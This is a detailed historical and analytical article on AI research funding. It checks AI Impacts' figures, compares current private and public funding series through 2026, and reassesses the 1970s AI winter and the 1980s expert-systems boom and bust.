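# AI research funding through boom and bust: the AI Impacts figures and the historical record

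## What do the AI Impacts figures measure, and how reliable are they?

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI) research through grants, military contracts and national programmes. Private funding comes from investors who buy shares in AI companies and from companies that pay for research out of their own revenue. The National Research Council reported in *Funding a Revolution* (1999) that most US federal support for AI had come from the Defense Department, especially its advanced research agency, DARPA (called ARPA in some periods).

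AI has a reputation for booms and busts. An "AI winter" is a period when AI funding and interest fall sharply after high expectations fail. In the usual account, the enthusiasm of the 1960s ended in a first winter from 1974 to 1980, a boom in expert systems (programs that perform a narrow task using hand-written rules taken from human specialists) ended in a second winter from 1987 to 1993, and machine learning brought a new boom in the 2010s. The winter dates come from the reference article *AI winter*, but *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, rejects the first winter altogether and says the second lasted two decades.

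Testing that story requires yearly figures, and a natural source is AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on when human-level AI might arrive and what its effects would be. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it as a nonprofit in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. The group gives two reasons for tracking money. Funding is an input to research, so it may help in forecasting progress, though whether more money produces more progress is a separate question. Investment also shows how promising investors think AI is. AI Impacts has mostly collected data on startup deals, which are enough to gauge investors' mood, but forecasting progress requires data on everything that pays for research, including the budgets of defence agencies and large firms.

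### Startup deals, 2012 to 2016

*Funding of AI Research* (2017), the older of AI Impacts' two funding pages, opens with figures from CB Insights, a firm that sells data on startups. CB Insights counted equity deals, in which a startup sells a share of itself for cash, and found 160 with AI startups worldwide in 2012 and 658 in 2016. The total value of the deals grew more than eightfold, to about $5 billion. The count includes companies that merely apply existing AI to healthcare or advertising, and excludes robotics hardware. AI Impacts called its conclusions provisional and warned that it had not checked whether the data were trustworthy or complete.

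AI Impacts put growth at around 30% a year for the number of deals and around 50% for their value, but both rates are too low. The 2012 and 2016 totals are four years apart, so the rise from 160 to 658 deals is growth of about 42% a year, and the eightfold rise in value is about 68% a year. AI Impacts probably counted five years of growth, from the start of 2012 to the end of 2016, which would give 33% and 52%, close to the published rates. That is one year too many, because the 2012 total already covers a whole year of deals.

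The growth rate makes a large difference to a forecast. At 50% a year, $5 billion grows to $38 billion by 2021, and at 68% it grows to $67 billion.

### The National Science Foundation series

For public money, AI Impacts relied on the budget of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of NSF's 2014 budget request, the agency provides about 82% of federal support for basic computer science research at universities. CISE funds AI through its Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) division, which also has programme areas on how people use computers and on managing information.

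IIS spending rose from $150.9 million in 2009 to an estimated $194.9 million in 2016, which is just under 4% a year in nominal terms and less after inflation. But AI Impacts described the growth as fairly even, at 9% a year over 21 years. That average depends heavily on the early years. For those, AI Impacts used a 2014 survey of the size of the AI field by Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They found that the IIS budget had mostly grown by between 4% and 20% a year since 1996, with a single jump of 60% in 2003, and had increased by 530% in total by 2011. If that means the budget rose to 5.3 times its 1996 level, the reading that reproduces the 9% average, IIS grew by about 12% a year up to 2011 and by little more than 3% a year from then to the 2017 request. Without the 2003 jump, the 21-year average drops to about 7%. Nobody involved explains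 the jump, which could be new money or a change in bookkeeping.

The 2009 starting point is a little doubtful too. NSF received an extra $3 billion that year under the economic stimulus act, and its chart of CISE spending includes stimulus money for 2009. The AI Impacts table shows no bulge in 2009 and no fall in 2010, so it probably leaves the stimulus out. If so, actual IIS spending in 2009 was higher than the table shows, and growth afterwards was even slower.

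In the table, total CISE spending jumps from $636 million in 2011 to $937 million in 2012, and the IIS share falls from 26.5% to 18.8%. AI Impacts noted the fall in the share but gave no reason for it. The cause was a change in bookkeeping, not a turn away from AI. In the 2013 budget year, NSF moved its Office of Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for shared computing facilities, into CISE, as a footnote in NSF's *Summary Tables* records. It restated the 2012 figures to match. The office accounts for $283.8 million of the 2012 total, including $71.6 million from earlier years that NSF had recovered and committed again. Without the office, CISE spent about $653 million in 2012, and the IIS share was 27%, slightly higher than the year before. The share rose to 20.5% in 2013 because the recovered money dropped out of the total, while IIS spending barely changed.

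It is harder to determine how much of the IIS budget goes to AI. In 2011 the division received $169 million. Muehlhauser and Sinick explicitly assumed that each of its three programmes received about a third, which gave $56 million for Robust Intelligence, the programme closest to AI, or 9% of NSF's computing budget. This is consistent with their other measures, which put AI at 8% of computer science journals, about 10% of publications and 13% of Turing Awards. But the one-third split is still a guess, and if Robust Intelligence had received half, the share would be 13%. *Where We're At*, a Future of Life Institute slide presentation, gives the estimate as "Approx $56M funding from NSF in 2011" without mentioning the assumed split.

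A later estimate suggests that IIS is a poor proxy for public AI research. Yamashita and colleagues, writing for the OECD in 2021, estimated the AI content of individual government-funded projects. By their count, summarised in ITIF's *Fact of the Week*, funding for AI-related research at NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) together grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, or nearly 17% a year. Much of that money must have gone to medical research or through other parts of NSF, which are not included in a series limited to one computing division.

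### Announcements, gaps and the years before 1996

The rest of the 2017 page lists government plans, mostly from news reports, but the list does not measure spending. The Pentagon intended to request $12–15 billion for AI weapon technology in its 2017 budget. Japan's ¥26 trillion covered its whole five-year plan for science and technology. China's $15 billion was a target for the size of the AI market, not a budget. Only South Korea's 1 trillion won ($840 million) by 2020 appears to be public money set aside for AI.

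AI Impacts said its figures leave out private funding other than equity deals, public research funding outside the United States, and international projects. A bigger gap is that the page has no figures before 1996 and nothing on DARPA's research budget, expert systems or the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's programme of 1983 to 1993 for advanced computers and machine intelligence. Muehlhauser and Sinick had not looked into DARPA either. The AI Impacts data therefore cover none of the AI winters in the usual timeline, although yearly federal totals for 1984 to 1988 survive elsewhere.

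Other AI Impacts pages do not fill this gap. None of the main headings on the AI Impacts wiki concerns AI winters, DARPA or expert systems. *AI timelines and strategies* (Constantin, 2015), a guest post published by AI Impacts, described a cycle with roughly 15 years between booms. Each boom was built on a few techniques that ran into limits and then lost their funding. The post gave no amounts and cited no funding data, and AI Impacts noted that guest posts do not necessarily reflect its views.

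For earlier years, the closest substitute for funding data is a count of publications. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, a period that includes both supposed winters, and then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. Five-year intervals can hide a short dip, and papers appear some time after the grants that fund them. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field shut down.

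### The 2023 page

*Recent trends in AI investment* (AI Impacts, 2023) looks at private money again, with a much larger dataset. Rick Korzekwa, the main author, used Crunchbase, a commercial company database, to find every private company labelled "Artificial Intelligence" or "Machine Learning" that had raised money between January 2018 and March 2023. These companies, about 9,000 in all, had raised $267 billion, adjusted for inflation. Korzekwa then dropped companies with less than $3 million in lifetime funding, which removed about half the companies, leaving 4,483, but only reduced the total raised to $263 billion.

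Funding averaged $36 billion a year from January 2018 to August 2020, rose to $87 billion in 2021, and fell to a rate of $37 billion a year between July 2022 and March 2023. These averages are consistent with the overall total, since they imply a rate of about $67 billion a year for the ten months they omit, on either side of the peak. The last average makes funding across the field look stronger than it was, because more than a third of the money in those nine months went to OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly through Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023. All other companies together were raising less than $25 billion a year.

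It is less certain what the money paid for. AI Impacts read the Crunchbase descriptions and websites of ten randomly chosen companies. Its impression was that most claimed to use AI, but that many used fairly simple technology or did not depend on AI for their core business. Ten is a very small sample. If five of the ten had been weak users of AI, the 95% confidence interval for the share of weak users among all the companies would have been about 19% to 81%. The sample also gives every company equal weight, while the money is very unevenly spread, so it cannot show what share of the dollars went to serious AI work.

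In the appendix, AI Impacts listed 16 notable AI labs with total funding of about $30.5 billion. Cruise, a self-driving car company, received nearly half of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic together received $12.3 billion. Even allowing for labs that the list missed, only a small part of the $267 billion went to companies known for advancing AI research. That total is a much better measure of investors' enthusiasm for anything labeled AI than of research funding.

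AI Impacts says its dataset leaves out government contracts, companies' spending from their own funds (such as Google's AI research) and any deals missing from Crunchbase. It found several missing deals while collecting the data but did not correct for them.

### Private and public money up to 2026

The fall after 2021 reversed in 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly series based on data from the firm Quid. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows global private investment in AI falling from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rising to $151.5 billion in 2024 and $344.7 billion in 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion of the 2025 total. A few very large deals account for much of the growth. There were 28 deals above $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was nearly 12% of the year's total. Funding was even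 more concentrated in early 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo received 65% of all venture investment worldwide in the first quarter, according to Granted AI (2026), a firm that helps people find grants.

Another current series comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) presents it for 2016 to 2025, with incomplete data up to April 2026. Like AI Impacts' figures, the series relies on Crunchbase, but it also includes mergers and acquisitions. Our World in Data adjusts it with the US consumer price index, and its explanation of that choice also applies to AI Impacts' 2023 figures. The adjustment shows what else the money could have bought but not how much AI it bought, and the price of some crucial AI technology has fallen fast. A forecaster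 who treats funding as an input to progress needs a measure of the amount of AI bought, which these figures don't provide.

Public money is harder to pin down, because the available totals count different things.

- The federal government's core AI research budget was $3.3 billion in the 2025 budget year, including $494 million at NSF and $314 million at DARPA, according to Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026). Granted AI elsewhere describes the same $3.3 billion as non-defence spending, which cannot be right if DARPA is in it.
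- Federal contracts and grants related to AI came to about $20.4 billion over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year on average, by Stanford HAI's count.
- Defense Department AI contracts in 2026 have a potential value of $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). Potential value is the most that a contract could come to pay over its whole life, and most of it is not for research. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) describes a shift by 2024 from short trial contracts to multiyear ones, which raises such ceilings even when yearly spending stays flat.

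The research budget is the closest of these to what AI Impacts wanted to track. Private investment in American AI companies in 2025 was about 87 times as large, though a good part of that money goes to computing and sales. The balance between public and private funding can be very different outside the United States. Chinese state-backed investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and Stanford HAI leaves that money out of its private investment series.

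The private series look alike on a chart, which makes it tempting to join them end to end. Their definitions do not allow it.

| Series | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 page (CB Insights) | Equity deals and convertible notes of AI startups, without robotics hardware | $5 billion in 2016 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 page (Crunchbase) | Funding of private companies with an AI label, adjusted for inflation | $87 billion in 2021 |
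| Stanford HAI, private investment (Quid) | Private financing of AI companies with over $1.5 million in funding since 2013 | $145.4 billion in 2021 |
| Stanford HAI, corporate investment (Quid) | Private financing plus acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | $360.7 billion in 2021 |

Quid's figure for private investment in 2021 is two-thirds higher than Crunchbase's. Different cut-offs and the inflation adjustment explain little of the gap, since the companies that AI Impacts dropped held only 1.5% of the money and the adjustment changes most of its totals by 10% or less. The rest must come from which companies each firm labels as AI and which deals it records.

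Joining the series would also distort estimates of growth. If CB Insights' $5 billion for 2016 were compared with Stanford's $344.7 billion for 2025, private funding would appear to have grown 69-fold in nine years. Stanford's corporate series, which uses one definition throughout, grew about 17-fold over the same years, from $33.8 billion to $581.7 billion.

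## Did funding for AI collapse in the 1970s?

American AI funding probably did not collapse in the 1970s, though speech recognition lost a large programme, robotics also lost money, and British research may have fared worse. The evidence is patchy because the yearly table of federal AI spending in the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) starts only in 1984. For earlier years, the evidence consists of a few laboratory budgets, the total spending of DARPA's computing office, and the accounts of historians and participants.

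### Who paid for early AI

The field began with a small private grant. In September 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College. The foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses. Companies paid for their own researchers to attend.

Military money soon followed, also on a modest scale. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for almost all of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and in return they supervised some of his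 mathematics students. IBM, a potential major private sponsor, lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

The scale of AI funding changed in 1962, when DARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, considered AI a key to better military command-and-control systems. Much of the AI money was part of larger programmes, which makes it hard to trace. Project MAC, an MIT project to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000, on AI.

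Stanford became another main centre after McCarthy moved there in 1963. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Programming, and Network Protocols* (Earnest, 1974), a progress report to DARPA, put the agency's budget for McCarthy's AI project at $1.25 million for the year to July 1974. A separate Stanford group, which applied AI to scientific problems, received another $200,000.

### Why the money was fragile

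The historian Thomas Haigh estimates in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that DARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. The agency did not require specific results. According to the National Research Council, it accepted unsolicited proposals and awarded contracts without competing bids.

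The funders and researchers knew each other well. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined DARPA, where he funded MIT generously. He later went back to MIT to run Project MAC, then returned to DARPA for a second term. This arrangement let researchers pursue long-term ideas with little paperwork, but a new director with different views could change the whole field's prospects. The National Science Foundation was no real alternative, since it made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s.

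Haigh argues that AI depended so heavily on government agencies partly because a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, and they needed large, expensive computers. Perhaps most important, for decades AI produced nothing with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors. Researchers therefore had to keep persuading the same few officials that a spectacular success was near.

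In the late 1950s, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such promises helped the field win money from DARPA, and that the field then lost its credibility when the promised machines failed to appear.

### ALPAC, 1966

The earliest large cut came well before the supposed winter and affected only machine translation. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored a scientific panel, ALPAC, to assess progress in the field. Its 1966 report was damning, and American funding for machine translation dried up.

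ALPAC shows how quickly a single critical review could end a line of research when all its sponsors were government agencies. But there was no general retreat from AI. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which was separate from the university's AI laboratory, opened its own AI centre the same year and became one of DARPA's four favoured sites. Most histories call the mid-1960s a golden age for the field.

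### The Mansfield Amendment, 1969

Historians disagree about when Congress restricted military research and what the restriction said. According to the National Research Council, the Mansfield Amendment became law on 19 November 1969 as part of the defence authorisation act for 1970. It limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's 1980s computing programme, describe the amendment as a ban on all basic research, which goes further than the quoted wording. They add that Congress repealed it the following year, but the Defense Department kept the internal policies it had adopted to comply.

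Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, instead describes a 1973 law that prohibited the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. He connects it with the agency's renaming from ARPA to DARPA, but Roland and Shiman date the new name to 1972, so a law passed in 1973 cannot have led to it. The provision Haigh describes also closely resembles the 1969 amendment. He probably misdated that amendment, since it seems unlikely that Congress passed a second law to the same effect.

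The amendment quickly reduced some military support for basic research, and several of the Defense Department's basic computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation. For AI, much of the change was in how DARPA justified its spending. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of IPTO in 1969, recalled that the office's submissions to Congress on AI now stressed possible impact over theory. He also needed to include more development work to defend the budget.

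Roberts had meanwhile turned AI into a formal programme with its own budget line, which made it easier for Congress and Pentagon officials to question. Researchers felt constrained, but the amendment did not stop DARPA from starting expensive AI projects. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year to speech understanding, about twice what the agency was spending on all AI work at Stanford a few years later.

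### The Lighthill report, 1973

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped explain the brain. He opposed attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence and was especially critical of robotics.

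According to Haigh, the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The report is usually blamed for a collapse of British support for AI, but if Haigh is right, hostility to the laboratory came before the review, and the report is weak evidence that disappointing results alone caused the cuts. The loss could still have been severe, because Edinburgh was the most important AI centre in the country, but Haigh gives no figure for it.

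The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is disputed. After it appeared, the Defense Department set up a panel, which included some leading AI researchers, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI and other institutions that had committed heavily to the field. The National Research Council takes this account partly from a 1982 history by James Fleck, but it also quotes Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later directed IPTO, as saying of the report that "it didn't affect this country." The report's effect is hard to isolate because the Mansfield Amendment had already pushed DARPA towards research with a clear military use.

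### Speech Understanding Research, 1971 to 1976

The end of DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme is the clearest American cut whose size is known. Roberts went ahead with the project against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended a much easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

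Roberts committed $15 million over five years and planned a second five-year project to follow. The main contracts went to five groups, including Carnegie Mellon University and SRI. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended the programme without funding the second project.

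Roland and Shiman write that DARPA drastically cut speech research because the work had missed its benchmarks, but the dispute over HARPY makes that explanation too simple. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device," and that many people felt it was too early to push for a working system. At the old rate, the cancelled follow-on would have received another $15 million. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, as part of the Strategic Computing Initiative.

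### What happened to DARPA's budget

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, ended much of the old informality. He expected every proposal to explain what was new, how to measure success and which milestones would show progress. He thought many AI programmes were too unfocused to qualify, and complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon," with no questions asked.

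According to Roland and Shiman, Heilmeier cut basic AI research but supported projects with a visible use. These included a simulated Navy command centre and Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. He also kept IPTO's total budget flat. In the early 1970s about 60% of the office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research, and under Heilmeier those shares roughly reversed.

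With a flat total budget, a fall from 60% to 40% is a cut of one third in basic research. US consumer prices rose by about 13% between 1975 and 1977, so if the budget was flat in nominal terms, the cut was about 40% in real terms, a serious loss for a university laboratory that depended on basic research funding. But the calculation covers all of IPTO's work, including computer networks, so the AI share may have changed differently. Some of the change may also have been relabelling, given what Roberts said about making the budget defensible. Applied research grew by about half before inflation, and some of that money also paid for AI.

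Funding tightened well beyond AI. DARPA's whole budget fell steadily in real terms from 1970 to 1976, according to congressional testimony by Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor, and had not regained its 1970 level by 1979. Federal funding for mathematics and computer science stagnated from the late 1960s and recovered only in the early 1980s. This wider decline also affected researchers who had made no promises about thinking machines, so broken promises can't explain it.

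### Was there a first AI winter?

The usual account, which dates the first AI winter to 1974–1980, relies heavily on the memories of people at the leading laboratories. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that DARPA wanted to teach some researchers a lesson and cut their contracts from two million dollars a year to "almost nothing". Moravec thought the researchers had trapped themselves because, having promised too much in one proposal, they felt unable to promise less in the next.

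Moravec may be right about particular contracts, but they can't have been typical. DARPA's budget for McCarthy's project at Stanford, one of the largest AI groups in the world, was only $1.25 million in 1973–74. The National Research Council also found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", though the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Individual projects may still have been cut deeply, and each laboratory may have shifted from basic to applied work, but the evidence rules out a general collapse in funding at the three universities that mattered most.

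Haigh goes further and denies that there was a first winter. His main evidence, in Communications of the ACM, is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM is the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 23% a year in what should have been the worst years of the winter, up from about 19% a year before. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s.

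These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not fall, and they fit the growth in publications that Muehlhauser and Sinick found. They are much weaker evidence about funding. SIGART's bulletin later described part of the American AI community as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Such people could join SIGART without receiving any money for AI research. The book counts are also weak evidence about funding, because they include books by critics who thought AI had failed.

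But Haigh has a good reason to distrust the older story. The researchers most exposed to DARPA's cuts were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience came to represent the whole field. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never had a large DARPA contract. A university that hired an AI lecturer was paying for AI research, but DARPA's budgets don't include that money. If an AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s were not one, though a researcher in robotics at SRI or in Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh could reasonably have thought otherwise.

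## How large was the boom of the 1980s, and what was cut when it ended?

Federal funding for AI in the United States grew about 2.6-fold between 1984 and 1988. DARPA then cut its AI programmes by roughly a third, but spending on its Strategic Computing Initiative continued until 1993, so the government's retreat was milder than is usually described. Companies that sold Lisp machines and general-purpose expert-system software did much worse. The depth of the bust as a whole is uncertain, because the yearly federal figures stop in 1988, before DARPA's main cuts.

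### What set off the boom

In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered an expert system called XCON to the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON turned a customer's requirements into a configuration that the factory could build, which had previously required a long round of checking and testing. The first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to Communications of the ACM, almost every textbook or magazine account of expert systems described XCON's success.

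A "knowledge engineer" built an expert system by interviewing specialists, writing their judgements as if-then rules and running test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer found the rule responsible and went back to the specialist to correct it. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules. Companies could also sell the engine without any rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled new companies forming at "what seemed like one a week."

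Public money followed, largely because the Japanese government had announced the Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme with a strong emphasis on AI and human language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested massively in the technology. He had a commercial interest, having co-founded AI companies.

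According to Roland and Shiman, many in Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union. DARPA already wanted to expand its computing research, and fear of Japan helped it sell the SCI in 1983 as a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion. In return, DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Britain and Europe started large computing programmes of their own.

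Some researchers were already worried by 1984. At that year's annual meeting of the main American AI society, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) described a worst case for the next five years, in which the SCI's vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would go under, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely, but noted that some people already called it the "AI Winter," after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

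### How much the government spent

The National Research Council gives federal totals for AI research with and without the SCI. The difference between them is the amount attributed to the SCI, which can be checked against the programme's budget. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Federal AI funding with the SCI | Without the SCI | Difference | SCI budget in Roland and Shiman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
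| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 49 | – |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 63 | 68.2 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 116 | 116, of which 104 was available |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 92 | 102.3 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 115 | 132 (or 115, in DARPA's own report) |

Funding grew by 27% a year with the SCI and 29% a year without it. Most of this growth came by 1986. Over the next two years the total rose by only 9%, about as much as US consumer prices, so federal funding had levelled off in real terms well before there was talk of a bust.

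DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but civilian agencies increased theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, so total basic funding barely changed. Even so, 1988 could still have been a bad year for researchers who depended on DARPA.

The table starts too late to show how sharply funding rose when the SCI began. John Alic reviewed Roland and Shiman's book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) and complained that it gave no sense of what DARPA or other agencies had spent on similar work before or after the programme. According to the book, though, DARPA's AI programme received about $14 million a year before the SCI, and the new money was due to raise that to $44 million. One observer saw a risk that the programme would have more money than scientists.

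### How much of it was AI?

The 1986 totals with and without the SCI differ by $116 million, the SCI's entire allocation for that year. The National Research Council's higher total therefore counts the whole programme as AI, including research on chips and parallel computers and $12 million that Congress had set aside for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The SCI's AI technology line, which paid for work on speech, language, vision and expert systems, was only $19.8 million.

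Depending on the definition of AI, the SCI contributed either $116 million or about $20 million to AI in 1986, which makes the federal total either $252 million or about $156 million. The smaller figures are probably too low, because they leave out the self-driving vehicle and the other military applications, which had separate budgets but which most people would call AI projects.

Even the totals without the SCI may be too high. With the SCI included, the National Research Council's tables list $179 million for AI research at DARPA in 1986. DARPA's main computing office had only $169.4 million that year for all its work, including networks and computer architecture. The other DARPA offices that ran part of the SCI had only about $20 million of its available money. The $179 million therefore seems to include almost all of DARPA's computing research.

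The estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than the estimate of total spending, since it is nearly the same with and without the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI). We can say only that the federal government spent between $100 million and $300 million a year on AI in the later 1980s, and the upper end requires a very broad definition of AI.

### The cuts of 1985 and 1986

The SCI never received the money in its original plan, which called for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. DARPA spent only $68.2 million on it in 1985, mostly because research on gallium arsenide chips and some other work moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

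Real cuts to the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI) came in the 1986 budget year, for which the administration had requested $142 million. Congress reduced defence research spending. Then, in December 1985, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic cuts to balance the federal budget. He exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Defense Department absorbed their share. Within DARPA, the computing offices took 62% of the cuts to technical offices and lost 31% of their budget. The SCI was left with $116 million, or $104 million after the Syracuse earmark.

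DARPA's priorities were changing too. James Tegnalia, its acting director in late 1985, cared much more about weapons than computers and withheld money from the computing office. In 1987 the agency spent $40 million on a programme for tanks and anti-tank weapons and $100 million on an experimental aerospace plane, while the SCI's budget slipped to $102.3 million.

These cuts were not a judgment on AI. The SCI's AI budget fell by only 8% in 1986, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and recovered to $22.9 million in 1987. Computer architecture, later the favourite of DARPA's managers, was cut much more, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million in 1986 and to $20.7 million in 1987.

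Roland and Shiman put the SCI's peak at $132 million in 1988, but they report in an endnote that DARPA's own annual report gave only $115 million, also with $12 million earmarked by Congress. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that Congress might have taken back money that DARPA had been slow to commit. The lower figure matches the National Research Council's tables. If it is right, there was no peak in 1988, because the SCI had about $103 million to spend after the earmark, almost the same as in each of the two previous years.

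### What Jack Schwartz ended

The budget figures rule out the common claim that the SCI cancelled its AI spending in 1988, but DARPA's attitude to AI did change. In late 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the agency's computing office. He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked fundamental ideas, and that a crash programme could not produce them. He wanted to put DARPA's limited money into technology that was already advancing quickly, especially parallel computers.

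Planned spending on AI and robotics by Schwartz's office, inside and outside the SCI, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz ended the self-driving land vehicle project. He also refused further support for Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two start-ups that DARPA had hired to develop expert-system software for use in almost any field. Both could finish their existing contracts, but with less funding. Spending on expert-systems research fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990.

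Other AI work survived or grew. Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, NavLab, and started programmes in neural networks and machine learning. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official who had at first pressed for deeper cuts, later restored much of the basic AI funding for 1991. Barry Boehm, who succeeded Schwartz in November 1989, also put money back into AI and started several new applications, including one that helped the military plan how to move troops and equipment.

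The SCI ended quietly on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. Its budgets up to 1988 total less than $470 million, even using the higher figure for 1988 and the National Research Council's figure for 1984. More than half of the money therefore came after the supposed cancellation.

It is unclear how much of that later money reached AI. By 1990, the SCI's work on parallel computers, chips and shared facilities was effectively a separate programme in high-performance computing, aimed at scientific calculation instead of machine intelligence. The White House then made high-performance computing a government-wide effort and requested $638 million for it in the 1992 budget, several times the most the SCI had received in any year. High-performance computing had replaced AI at the centre of DARPA's computing plans, though AI kept some of its funding.

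### Lisp machines

The Lisp machine business collapsed mainly because ordinary computers caught up. DARPA had been an important customer, accounting for a substantial part of demand in a small market. The Good Science Project's history of the SCI's equipment purchases describes a first order in March 1984 for 30 machines from Symbolics, which cost $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each. By the end of 1985, DARPA had spent more than $8 million on Lisp machines for its researchers.

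By 1986, those researchers had almost all come to prefer general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems. These cost a third or a quarter as much, ran Lisp well enough and were useful for other work too. The SCI eventually spent over $15 million on equipment for its researchers, most of it on machines that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years.

The fall in Lisp machine sales was a disaster for the manufacturers and their investors, but it is weak evidence that demand for AI fell. The market shrank in dollar terms partly because AI research had become cheaper. A laboratory could buy a $30,000 workstation instead of a $90,000 Lisp machine and do much the same research.

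### Expert systems

Expert systems had deeper problems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes them as brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, so people had to update the rules whenever products or procedures changed. Many also handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because they spend most of their day on other work.

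Shells were a poor product for a related reason. Most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting and encoding specialist knowledge, and a shell left that work to the customer. Buyers wanted finished systems for their own industry. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both fell back on consulting and custom software after their general-purpose tools disappointed.

Maintenance was expensive even for XCON, the industry's showcase. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. If each person cost $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would have been about $6 million, well below the savings that DEC claimed. XCON may therefore have remained a good investment, but few companies had enough orders that complex to justify such a large team. A shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up wages.

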